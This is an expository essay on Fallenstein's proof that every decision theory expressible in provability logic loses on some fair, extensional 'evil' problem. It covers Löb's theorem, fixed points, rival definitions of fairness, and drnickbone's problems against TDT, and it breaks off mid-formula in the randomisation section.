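# Evil decision problems: why every modal decision theory fails on some fair problem

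## Agents and decision problems written in provability logic

In 2014 Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proved that for every decision theory expressible in provability logic, there is a fair decision problem on which that theory gets less than the best outcome while a trivial rival gets the best. A decision problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the action the agent takes, not on how the agent chose it.

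In this setting, a decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a situation and returns an action. Provability logic is a small formal language for statements about what a mathematical theory can and cannot prove. It applies to decision theory when an agent works out the consequences of its actions by proving theorems, in a world that may contain predictions of what the agent will do.

drnickbone, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, first made the argument informally in 2012. The formal method came from research on cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that read each other's source code and decide whether to cooperate by looking for proofs about each other. By early November 2014, Vladimir Slepnev had applied this method to updateless decision theory (UDT), a proposal on which an agent picks the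 strategy that would be best for all copies of its algorithm together. Fallenstein then defined "decision theory" and "decision problem" in general terms in the same logic and proved the result within days.

The dates listed for Fallenstein's posts are out of order. The links under *A primer on provability logic*, Fallenstein's introduction to the tools, give 10 January 2015 for the post with the impossibility proof and 15 November 2014 for its sequel. But the sequel refers to the proof as the previous day's work, so the proof dates from mid-November 2014. The January date probably reflects a later edit or reposting.

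### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem a reliable predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone, and otherwise nothing. The agent then takes either the second box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Slepnev had already written this story as a program in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A universe program U calls an agent program A, roughly like this:

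```
U():
    first  = 1000
    second = 1000000 when A() is 1, else 0
    when A() is 1, the payoff is second
    when A() is 2, the payoff is first + second
```

The call to A that determines what goes in the second box is the prediction, and the later call is the choice. Both calls run the same program and return the same answer, so the payoff is $1,000,000 if A returns 1 and $1,000 if A returns 2. No agent can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes after being predicted to take only one.

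U can run A, but A cannot run U to find out what an action leads to, because U would call A, A would call U again, and neither would ever return an answer. Barasz and colleagues point out the same regress between two players who each try to simulate the other.

The agent A has to reason about the universe U. A can contain the source code of U, and even its own, by a standard trick ("quining") that lets a program reconstruct its own source code. It can then look for a proof that A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000. This implication follows from the source code of U, however A is written.

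Slepnev gave the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. The agent can use it to find out whether a proof exists, however long the proof might be. This removes proof lengths from the mathematics, but it is a serious idealisation because no real computer can run such an agent. Barasz and colleagues argue that the idealisation matters little in their own setting, because versions of their agents that search only up to some large proof length behave the same way, given suitable parameters.

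### Peano Arithmetic and the box

The agents search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. Gödel showed how to give every formula and every proof a code number, so PA can express "there is a proof of φ" as a sentence about numbers. That sentence is written □φ and read "PA proves φ". The symbol ⊤ stands for a trivial truth and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ reads "PA proves a contradiction" and ¬□⊥ reads "PA is consistent".

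Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) adds an operator, □, to ordinary propositional logic. It has two axioms for □, □(φ→ψ) → (□φ→□ψ) and □(□φ→φ) → □φ, and a rule that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with arithmetical sentences. The direction from GL to PA is called soundness, and the converse is called completeness. Robert Solovay established completeness, which is much harder to prove, in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. One can therefore reason informally about PA and transfer the conclusion to GL. No algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given sentence, but an algorithm can decide whether GL proves a given formula.

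Most of what follows rests on Löb's theorem (1955): if PA proves □φ→φ, then PA proves φ. This is surprising because PA proves only truths, so □φ→φ is true for every φ, yet PA proves it only when it also proves φ.

To prove Löb's theorem, suppose PA proves □φ→φ. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ→φ, so ψ amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". If PA proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ→φ, and it proves □ψ because PA can verify any proof that exists. It therefore proves φ. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □ψ→□φ. Together with the assumption □φ→φ, this gives □ψ→φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ, then □ψ, and then φ.

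Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The formula □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥. If PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove a contradiction. PA is consistent, so it does not prove ¬□⊥.

Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the cooperation paper, explains MIRI's interest in this subject in MIRI's *New report*, which announces a tutorial on Löb's theorem. His reason is that an algorithm that counts its own output among the facts about its universe already involves self-reference, and the theorem is a clean example of what happens then. FairBot, the simplest interesting agent of Barasz and colleagues, illustrates the theorem. It plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate, and it cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Let C be the sentence "FairBot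 cooperates with its copy". By FairBot's definition, PA proves C↔□C, so it proves □C→C. Löb's theorem then yields C, so the two copies cooperate without either simulating the other.

### Fixed points

The sentence C is a solution of the equation p↔□p. Some equations of this sort have no solution, such as p↔¬p, while every sentence solves p↔p. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 that if every occurrence of p on the right-hand side is inside a box, the equation has a solution that is unique up to provable equivalence.

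A formula is fully modalized if all its variables stand inside boxes, so that it depends only on what is provable about them. By the fixed point theorem, every fully modalized formula F(p) has a fixed point, which is a formula H without p such that GL proves H↔F(H). H is unique up to provable equivalence in GL. The theorem extends to systems of equations in several variables, and algorithms can compute the solutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example F(p) = ¬□p, whose fixed point is ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence "I am not provable" is thus provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent.

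### Agents, problems and theories

Fallenstein's definitions replace the programs with lists of formulas. A modal agent with m available actions is a list A₁, …, Aₘ of formulas without variables, such that GL proves that exactly one of them is true. The formula Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.

A modal decision problem is a universe with a slot for the agent. It consists of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a), and again GL proves that exactly one is true. The letter a abbreviates the variables a₁, …, aₘ, which stand for the agent's possible actions, and Pⱼ(a) means that outcome j follows. Outcomes are numbered from best to worst, and those the agent likes equally well count as one. Newcomb's problem has two formulas, P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬a₁, where outcome 1 is getting the $1,000,000.

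A modal decision theory is an agent that takes the decision problem as a parameter. It is a list of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), where u abbreviates u₁, …, uₙ for the possible outcomes and Tᵢ(u) means "take action i". It must be provable that exactly one of the formulas is true, and the formulas must also be fully modalized.

The condition applies to the theory and not to the problem because of the regress in Slepnev's program. The universe can run the agent and use its output, so a problem may mention the agent's action outside any box. The agent can only prove things about the universe, so a theory may mention outcomes only inside boxes. Without this restriction, some pairings of a theory with a problem have no solution. For example, the rule "take action 1 if outcome 2 occurs, otherwise action 2" mentions an outcome outside any box. In Newcomb's problem, outcome 2 occurs exactly when the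 agent does not take action 1, so an agent following this rule would take action 1 exactly when it does not.

With the restriction in place, every theory takes one definite action on every problem. To see this, put the problem into the theory's slot, which gives T(P(a)). Each uⱼ stood inside a box, so every aᵢ in the formula Pⱼ(a) that replaces it now stands inside a box too, even if it stood outside all boxes in the problem itself. The combined formulas are fully modalized. The fixed point theorem then supplies a list A such that GL proves

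A ↔ T(P(A)),

which is shorthand for Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for each action i. Any other solution is provably equivalent to this one, so there is no ambiguity about what the theory does. Nor is there any about what it gets. The outcome is P(A), and GL allows the exchange of provably equivalent formulas anywhere, even inside boxes.

One theory takes action 1 if PA proves that the best outcome occurs, and action 2 otherwise, so T₁(u) = □u₁ and T₂(u) = ¬□u₁. On Newcomb's problem, the equation for its action is A₁↔□A₁, the same as FairBot's, and by Löb's theorem the solution is ⊤. The theory takes only the second box and gets $1,000,000. Another theory takes action 1 if PA proves that the *worse* outcome occurs, so T₁(u) = □u₂. Its equation is A₁↔□¬A₁, and the solution is □⊥. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so this theory takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

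A theory is optimal on a problem if it gets the best outcome that any modal decision theory gets on that problem. Modal decision theories include some that ignore the problem completely, such as "always take action 1", which sets T₁(u) to ⊤ and the formula for every other action to ⊥. These formulas contain no variables, so they are trivially fully modalized. This theory is optimal on Newcomb's problem.

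### Evaluating formulas level by level

The formula □⊥ was easy to judge, but fixed points can be long, and it is then not obvious whether they are true. A mechanical method can determine this. Modal logicians evaluate formulas at "possible worlds", and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. For formulas of GL without variables, it is enough to arrange the worlds as levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, with all lower levels accessible from each level.

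The formula ⊥ is false at every level, and "not", "and" and "if … then" work as usual within each level. The formula □φ is true at level n if φ is true at all levels below n. Level 0 has nothing below it, so every formula of the form □φ is true there.

| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
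| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |

At level 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at level 0. □□⊥ is still true at level 1 because □⊥ is true at level 0, the only level below it. □□⊥ is false at level 2 because □⊥ is false at level 1.

As the levels rise, a boxed formula can change its value only once, from true to false, because a single failure of φ makes □φ false at every level above it. A formula without variables is a finite combination of boxed formulas and constants, so its value eventually stops changing. This final value is the formula's truth value in the natural numbers, but PA proves the formula only if it is true at every level. The last row of the table therefore illustrates Gödel's second theorem, since ¬□⊥ is false at level 0 and true at every higher level, which makes it true but unprovable in PA.

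Adding the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA removes level 0, and adding ¬□□⊥ removes levels 0 and 1. For any given formula without variables, a strong enough axiom of this kind removes all the levels at which the formula's value still changes, so PA with that axiom proves or refutes the formula. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* notes that the proof is in George Boolos's work on provability logic.

One can also use the levels to solve fixed point equations. In A₁↔□¬A₁, the right-hand side's value at each level depends only on A₁'s values at lower levels, so one can fill in the row for A₁ from left to right. Every boxed formula is true at level 0, so A₁ is true there. Then ¬A₁ is false at level 0, so A₁ is false at every later level. This is the row for □⊥, which is the solution of the equation.

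Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, who helped write the cooperation paper, wrote a program that computes in this way what modal agents do against each other. In February 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, extended it to the modal version of UDT and tried it on a variant of Newcomb's problem. Its output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and the mistake was in their proof.

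## What makes a decision problem fair

A decision theory can do poorly on a problem without recommending a bad choice. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (drnickbone, 2012) gives an example called Discrimination. Omega, a reliable predictor, presents the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. Box A always contains $1,000. Box B is empty if the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT), and otherwise it contains $1,000,000. Under TDT, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed, an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. A TDT agent can get at most $1,000, by taking both boxes, while any other agent who takes both gets $1,001,000.

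This doesn't show whether TDT is a good theory, because the same trick can be used against or in favour of any theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) imagine an "alphabetical decision theory" that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. It does badly on almost every problem, but very well if a predictor rewards the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else. They conclude that no theory can outperform all others in all settings.

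Comparing decision theories requires setting aside problems in which agents are punished for their decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such punishment unfair because agents can choose their actions but not the procedure they implement. It is fair to punish an agent for its action or for an accurate prediction of that action. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, since anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason for taking it.

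### The dispute over Problem 1

drnickbone looked for a problem that meets this standard and still defeats TDT. In his Problem 1, Omega announces that before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent took only box B, Omega put $1,000,000 in box B. If the simulated agent took both boxes, Omega left box B empty. Box A holds $1,000 either way.

A TDT agent reasons as it does in Newcomb's problem. Whatever it decides, the simulated agent decided too, so it would get $1,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. It therefore takes only box B. An agent with any other theory can follow this reasoning, infer that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. Omega could widen the gap by putting up to $1,000,000 in box A, in which case the other agents would get up to twice as much as the TDT agent.

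drnickbone considers this at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends on which boxes the agent picks and not on how it chose them. Omega never checks who is in the room. Box B is full for every visitor, and every visitor faces the same payoffs: $1,000,000 for one box and $1,001,000 for two.

Readers disagreed in the comments. One said the problem names the theory in a slightly hidden way, and proposed TDT-prime, a theory that differs from TDT only in some way that ought to be irrelevant. A TDT-prime agent can tell that it is not the simulated agent, so it takes both boxes and wins. Another commenter objected that every agent except the TDT agent knows it is not in the simulation. The TDT agent lacks this information because of what it is, not because of any decision it makes.

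A variant from the same thread removes some of this asymmetry by giving each theory an equal chance of being simulated. Omega tosses a coin. On tails it simulates a TDT agent, and on heads it simulates an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), which considers only what its action causes and therefore takes both boxes. The TDT agent takes one box and averages $500,000. The CDT agent takes both and averages $501,000 (the comment says $500,500, but box A adds the full $1,000 however the coin lands). The TDT agent would not gain by taking both boxes, because box B would then always be empty and both agents would get $1,000. A reply in the thread argued that the CDT agent is still the one making a mistake, since either agent adds about half a million dollars to its own average by taking one box. That seems right, but the CDT agent still ends up with more money because the TDT agent's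 choice fills box B for both of them, and the CDT agent also takes box A.

The two sides mean different things by "the same problem". Problem 1 is the same for every agent if a problem consists only of the payoffs for each action. But if a problem also includes what the agent's choice determines, the TDT agent faces a worse problem than the others. It can never take both boxes and find box B full, because the simulated agent would have taken both too.

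### Extensionality

Fallenstein's formal definition of fairness uses the schedule of payoffs. A modal decision problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Here a and b are the lists of action formulas for two agents, and a↔b means that the lists agree on every action. A problem is provably extensional if GL proves this formula.

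We can often show that a problem is fair by checking that the variables for the agent's action appear only outside boxes. Each formula Pⱼ(a) is then an ordinary logical combination of a₁, …, aₘ and possibly boxed formulas that do not mention the agent. Two agents that agree on every aᵢ must agree on any such combination. The fairness condition is therefore a propositional tautology, which GL proves.

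Newcomb's problem and Problem 1 both pass this check. In Problem 1, let the fixed formula s mean that the simulated TDT agent takes only box B, and let a₁ mean that the actual agent does. The four outcomes, from best to worst, are s∧¬a₁ ($1,001,000), s∧a₁ ($1,000,000), ¬s∧¬a₁ ($1,000) and ¬s∧a₁ (nothing). The formula s may contain any number of modal operators (□), but it has no variable for the actual agent.

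One might expect every modal problem to be extensional, since GL allows the exchange of provably equivalent formulas even inside boxes. But this rule requires a proof that the formulas are equivalent, and two actions can agree in fact without provably agreeing. Fallenstein's counterexample puts ⊤ and ¬□⊥ into a box. If agreement in fact were enough, GL would prove

(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥).

The left side is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The right side is equivalent to □¬□⊥, because □⊤ is a theorem. The formula therefore reduces to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, or "if PA is consistent, then PA proves that it is consistent". This is false by Gödel's second theorem, and GL proves only true statements, so GL does not prove the formula.

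The same example works with agents. One agent always takes action 1, so its formula for that action is ⊤. Another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 otherwise, so its formula is ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, so both take action 1. Suppose a predictor gives the best outcome to exactly those agents that PA proves take action 1, which makes P₁(a) = □a₁. Then only the first agent gets the best outcome, even though both take the same action.

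A problem can be fair even if a variable appears inside a box. For example, a₁ ∧ (□a₁ ∨ ¬□a₁) contains boxes but is equivalent to a₁.

### Problems that depend on code, proofs or actions

Some decision problems depend on the agent's code itself, as Discrimination does. Others depend on what is provable about the agent's action, and others only on the action.

A modal decision problem depends on an agent only through the formulas for its action, not its source code, so agents with provably equivalent formulas get the same outcome even if their programs differ. Barasz and colleagues prove a similar theorem about players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike. CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code, is therefore not a modal agent.

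Modal problems can, however, depend on what is provable, and this alone rules out a theory that is optimal on all of them. LaVictoire showed this with a pair of universes he worked out with Herreshoff, in which the agent has two possible actions and there are two possible outcomes.

- In universe 1, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it takes action 1, so P₁(a) = □a₁.
- In universe 2, the agent gets the good outcome if and only if PA proves that it does not take action 1, so P₁(a) = □¬a₁.

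The decision theory "always take action 1" wins universe 1, because PA proves ⊤, and "always take action 2" wins universe 2, because PA proves ¬⊥. No modal decision theory wins both universes, even though each is easy to win alone.

To prove this, take any modal decision theory T. By the fixed point theorem, there is a formula A₁ which says that T takes action 1 in universe 1, and a formula B₁ which says that T takes action 1 in universe 2. The proof first shows that GL proves

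□⊥ → (A₁ ↔ B₁).

Since T is fully modalized, its formula for action 1 is a Boolean combination of boxed formulas and constants. If PA proves a contradiction (□⊥), it proves everything, so every boxed formula is true. The whole combination then has the same truth value whichever decision problem T is given, so T takes the same action in both universes.

Suppose T wins both universes. Then PA proves A₁ and ¬B₁, so it proves that A₁ and B₁ differ. But PA also proves that they agree if □⊥ is true. PA therefore proves ¬□⊥, its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

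The levels introduced earlier give a shorter argument that T cannot win in both universes. At level 0, every boxed formula is true, so T takes the same action in every universe. But T must take action 1 at every level to win universe 1, and must not take it at any level to win universe 2.

For example, take the theory with T₁(u) = □u₁, which won Newcomb's problem. In universe 1 its equation is A₁↔□□A₁. The solution is ⊤, and the theory wins. In universe 2 the equation is B₁↔□□¬B₁, which one can solve level by level:

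| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | true | true | false | false |
| □¬B₁ | true | false | false | false |
| □□¬B₁ | true | true | false | false |

The final value of B₁ is false, so the theory takes action 2. It still gets the bad outcome in universe 2, because ¬B₁ is false at levels 0 and 1 and PA therefore does not prove it. "Always take action 2" takes the same action and gets the good outcome, so universe 2 is not extensional.

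According to LaVictoire, the difference is between predicting the agent and running it. Slepnev's predictor runs the agent, so it cannot be wrong. The predictor in LaVictoire's universes searches for a proof that the agent will act a certain way, and it can fail to find one even when the agent does act that way. Fallenstein's positive theorem about modal UDT applies only to provably extensional problems, so it does not cover this pair.

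Barasz and colleagues had already found related obstacles to optimality in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whenever two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Also, no modal agent that defects against unconditional defectors can reach mutual cooperation with every sufficiently slow-moving partner.

### Rival definitions of fairness

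Outside provability logic, people have defined fair problems in several ways, usually to suit a particular decision theory. The narrowest definition, which suits CDT, says that the outcome may depend on the act the agent has actually taken and on nothing else about the agent. This excludes Newcomb's problem, because the outcome there also depends on a prediction made before the act.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, describes two wider classes of fair problems. For TDT, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on what the agent does given the observations it actually made. For updateless theories, the payoff may also depend on what the agent would do given observations it never made. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *fair problem class* uses a similarly wide definition, which lets payoffs depend on choices and policies but not directly on the algorithm behind them.

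The mechanical blackmail problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper falls between the two. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She can predict the agent perfectly, and she starts the program and sends her letter only if the agent would pay on receiving it. An agent that would refuse keeps its money because of how it would have responded to a letter it never receives.

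| What the outcome may depend on | Newcomb's problem | Mechanical blackmail | Discrimination | Problem 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act already taken | unfair | unfair | unfair | fair |
| Behaviour given the actual observations | fair | unfair | unfair | fair |
| The whole policy | fair | fair | unfair | fair |

All three definitions exclude Discrimination but allow Problem 1. This is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares. Their functional decision theory (FDT), a later relative of TDT, tells an agent to choose the best output for its decision function. They suggest that such a theory may match or beat every rival on fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. But in a footnote they consider a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent. Fiona always loses this game, while agents using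 other theories might win.

They call the game intuitively unfair to Fiona. They think her result should be compared with that of Carl, a CDT agent, in a game that punishes acting like Carl. They admit that they know of no principled way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, and at the end of the paper they still want a simple formal criterion of fairness. Fallenstein had stated such a criterion, extensionality, three years earlier. But the game against Fiona is fair by that criterion, so they could not adopt it and keep their hope for FDT.

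The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that how well FDT compares with other theories on fair problems varies with the meaning of "depends". If it refers to what an action is evidence for, evidential decision theory (EDT), which picks the action that would be the best news, often does better than FDT. Followers of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz grants that there may be a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but considers it tailored to FDT.

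One of Schwarz's counterexamples has much the same structure as Problem 1, with the agent's father in place of Omega's simulation. An agent is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make its life miserable. It also has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent reasons that if FDT advised against having children, it would probably never have been born. It prefers a miserable life to none, so it has children. A CDT agent with the same father takes its own existence as settled, has no children and lives better.

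A more recent proposal states fairness in causal terms. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, ranks theories by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker could make everyone in a population follow them. He proves that "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to do what would give that agent the most utility, is optimal by this measure under two assumptions. One is that the agents' relevant beliefs are correct. The other is that

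U(a, d) = U(a) for every action a and decision theory d,

where U is the agent's utility. In words, if one holds the action fixed and changes the theory, the agent's utility stays the same.

This looks a lot like extensionality, but Newcomb's problem fails it. Sjölander allows the predictor to pick up signs of the agent's theory, such as body language or neural activity. The theory then affects the contents of the box independently of the agent's action. Whether CDT or EDT does better depends on Δ, the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT does better when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT does better when Δ exceeds a tenth of a percentage point.

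Newcomb's problem is unfair by Sjölander's condition, which lets us change the agent's theory, and with it the prediction, while holding the action fixed. It is fair by the modal condition, because there the prediction and the action are the same formula and so cannot differ. Problem 1, which drnickbone built to defeat TDT, is fair by both conditions, since Omega simulates a TDT agent whatever theory the visitor follows.

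## How to build the problem that defeats a given theory

Problem 1 defeats TDT because Omega simulates a TDT agent regardless of who is in the room. Fallenstein's construction defeats any modal decision theory T in the same way, as long as there are at least two actions and two outcomes. A predictor works out what T would do on this same problem. An agent that acts differently from T gets the best outcome, and one that acts the same way gets the second best. Fallenstein calls this the "evil" problem for T.

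To make T lose while others win, the predictor has to simulate T for every visitor. A comment on *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a game in which Omega instead simulates the visitor and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated visitor did not choose. Every deterministic visitor loses that game, so losing it does not count against any particular theory.

### The construction

Let a be the list of action formulas for the actual agent, and let b hold the place of T's own action. As before, a↔b means that the two lists agree on every action. The payoffs are:

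F₁(a, b) = ¬(a ↔ b)

F₂(a, b) = (a ↔ b)

Fⱼ(a, b) = ⊥ for every other outcome j

(Stored copies of Fallenstein's post print a negation in F₂ as well. That must be a misprint, because F₁ and F₂ would then be the same formula and it could never be the case that exactly one of them is true.)

The next step is to replace b with what T really does. This looks circular, since T's action depends on the problem and the problem contains T's action. But T is fully modalized, so every b in T(F(b, b)) stands inside a box, and the fixed point theorem supplies a list B of formulas without variables such that GL proves

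B ↔ T(F(B, B)).

Here B fills both places because T is the agent as well as the target of the prediction. The evil problem frees the agent's place again and leaves the prediction as it is:

P(a) = F(a, B).

### Why it works

P is a decision problem, since exactly one of ¬(a↔B) and (a↔B) is true. It is also provably extensional, because B contains no variables and so the agent's action appears in P only outside boxes.

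T's action on P is the solution A of the equation A↔T(P(A)). By definition P(B) is F(B, B), so the equation for B is the same as B↔T(P(B)), and B is a solution. Fixed points are unique up to provable equivalence, so B is what T does on P. According to *A primer on provability logic*, uniqueness covers solutions written in the language of arithmetic as well as those written in GL, so it makes no difference how someone programs T.

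T gets outcome 2, because P₂(B) is B↔B, a tautology.

Exactly one formula in B is true, say Bᵢ. For any other action k, the theory "always take action k" acts differently from B, so it gets outcome 1. Evaluating B level by level is enough to find out which constant theories win. PA may not be able to prove the win for some of them, but it can always prove that the theory "take action 2 if B₁ is true, and action 1 otherwise" wins, because that theory's formula for action 1 is ¬B₁, which can't agree with B₁.

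The proof does not depend on how good the second outcome is. If we put (a↔b) in the slot for the worst outcome and ⊥ in the slots in between, T gets the worst outcome while its rivals still get the best.

There is also a shortcut for calculating B. F₁(B, B) is a contradiction and F₂(B, B) is a tautology, and GL allows the exchange of equivalent formulas inside T's boxes, so

B ↔ T(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥).

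The right-hand side is what T does on a hopeless problem, where every agent gets outcome 2 no matter what it does. T therefore acts on its evil problem exactly as it would on the hopeless one, where its choice is harmless because it can't change the outcome.

For the theory with T₁(u) = □u₁, which won on Newcomb's problem, B₁ is □⊥. Because □⊥ is false, the theory takes action 2 on its evil problem, and "always take action 1" beats it.

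### Who loses besides T

P gives outcome 2 to every agent that acts as T does, whatever its reasons, as fairness requires. Barasz and colleagues mention a much cruder way to make a chosen program X lose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is to pair it with an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. That opponent inspects the code, so it cooperates with a program that behaves exactly like X but is written differently, whereas P would give both programs the same outcome.

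This prevents TDT-prime from avoiding Problem 1 through an irrelevant difference from TDT. In the modal setting, a copy of T with an extra comment in its code satisfies the same equation and takes the same action. A variant that acts differently on P is a different theory and has its own evil problem. A commenter in the drnickbone thread also points out that if variants of TDT can treat their decisions as separate whenever their code differs, they may fail to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as differently written CliqueBots do.

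Another comment compares this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If you add an unprovable Gödel sentence to a set of axioms, the larger set has a Gödel sentence of its own. Similarly, if you patch a decision theory to do the right thing on its evil problem, the patched theory has a new evil problem.

### Modal UDT on its own evil problem

The evil problem for a crude theory such as "always take action 1" is one in which action 2 is better. Modal UDT is a more serious candidate because it looks for the best outcome that some action provably leads to.

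Consider the version that searches for proofs in PA, with two actions and two outcomes. Write A₁ and A₂ for its actions and U₁ and U₂ for the outcomes it gets. It makes these checks in order and stops at the first success:

1. If PA proves A₁→U₁, take action 1.
2. If PA proves A₂→U₁, take action 2.
3. If PA proves A₁→U₂, take action 1.
4. If PA proves A₂→U₂, take action 2.

On the evil problem PA proves that this agent gets outcome 2, so U₁ is equivalent to ⊥ and U₂ to ⊤. Check 1 then amounts to a search for a proof of ¬A₁, and check 2 to a search for a proof of ¬A₂. Check 3 always succeeds, so the agent never reaches check 4. It takes action 1 if check 1 succeeds or check 2 fails:

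A₁ ↔ (□¬A₁ ∨ ¬□¬A₂).

Since A₂ is equivalent to ¬A₁, this is a fixed point equation in one unknown, and we can solve it level by level, starting from the bottom.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1: □(A₁→U₁) | true | false | false |
| Check 2: □(A₂→U₁) | true | true | false |
| Check 3: □(A₁→U₂) | true | true | true |
| Action taken | 1 | 2 | 1 |

At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so check 1 succeeds and the agent takes action 1. At level 1 check 1 fails, because the agent took action 1 at level 0. Check 2 succeeds, because the agent did not take action 2 at level 0, so the agent takes action 2. At level 2 check 1 still fails, and check 2 now fails because the agent took action 2 at level 1, so the agent moves on to check 3 and takes action 1. Nothing changes at higher levels. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* states that the values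 settle by the level equal to the number of boxes in the equation, which here is two.

The final value is the true one, so modal UDT takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. An agent that always takes action 2 gets the best outcome, and one that always takes action 1 gets the same outcome as modal UDT, as fairness requires.

Modal UDT would have to go beyond PA to find out that action 2 wins. "Always take action 2" wins if A₁ is true, but PA does not prove A₁, because A₁ is false at level 1. Check 2 could not have succeeded in reality either. For this agent, proving A₂→U₁ amounts to proving that it does not take action 2. If PA had proved this and check 1 had failed, the agent would have taken action 2, so PA would have proved something false.

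### Randomising

All modal agents are deterministic, but a commenter on Fallenstein's post argued that the difficulty disappears if the agent randomises and the universe can't observe the randomness, so an optimal theory might still exist.

When there are only two options, an agent can avoid defeat by choosing at random. Suppose it picks a box by tossing a fair coin, and the prize goes into the box that a simulated copy, tossing its own coin, did not pick. The prize is then equally likely to be in either box, so the agent wins half the time, and so does any rival.

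drnickbone had already constructed a problem that randomising doesn't solve. In Problem 2 of *Problematic Problems for TDT* there are ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000. A visitor who takes more than one box keeps nothing. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times to find the box that it is least likely to take, and has put the money there. If several boxes tie, the money goes in the one with the lowest number.

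The ten probabilities add up to at most one, so the least likely box has a probability of at most 10%. The TDT agent does best by choosing all ten boxes with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and the agent wins one time in ten. Any other agent can work out where the money is and take box 1 with certainty. With more boxes, the TDT agent's chance of winning can be made as small as one likes. Omega needs to know only the probabilities, not how any random choice turns out. A commenter noted that the same design works against any decision theory.

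The problem depends on the rule for ties, because if Omega chose among tied boxes at random, every visitor would win 10% of the time. One commenter objected that Omega can't detect an exact tie by running simulations, since a finite sample only gives approximate frequencies. drnickbone replied that Omega could analyse the program and prove the probabilities equal, or could treat frequencies as tied if they show no significant difference after a billion runs. With the second method, the TDT agent might win slightly more than 10% of the time. He admitted that a proof of equality could be hard to find, because a program can keep asking for more random bits depending on the ones it has already drawn.

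The commenter's hope was that if Omega's response varied smoothly with the agent's probabilities, there would always be some mixture that no rival could beat. Standard fixed point theorems do guarantee such a mixture, but it may be a bad one to choose. Problem 1 is an example. Suppose the TDT agent takes only box B with probability p, so that the independent simulation fills box B with probability p. Its average winnings are

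$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p),

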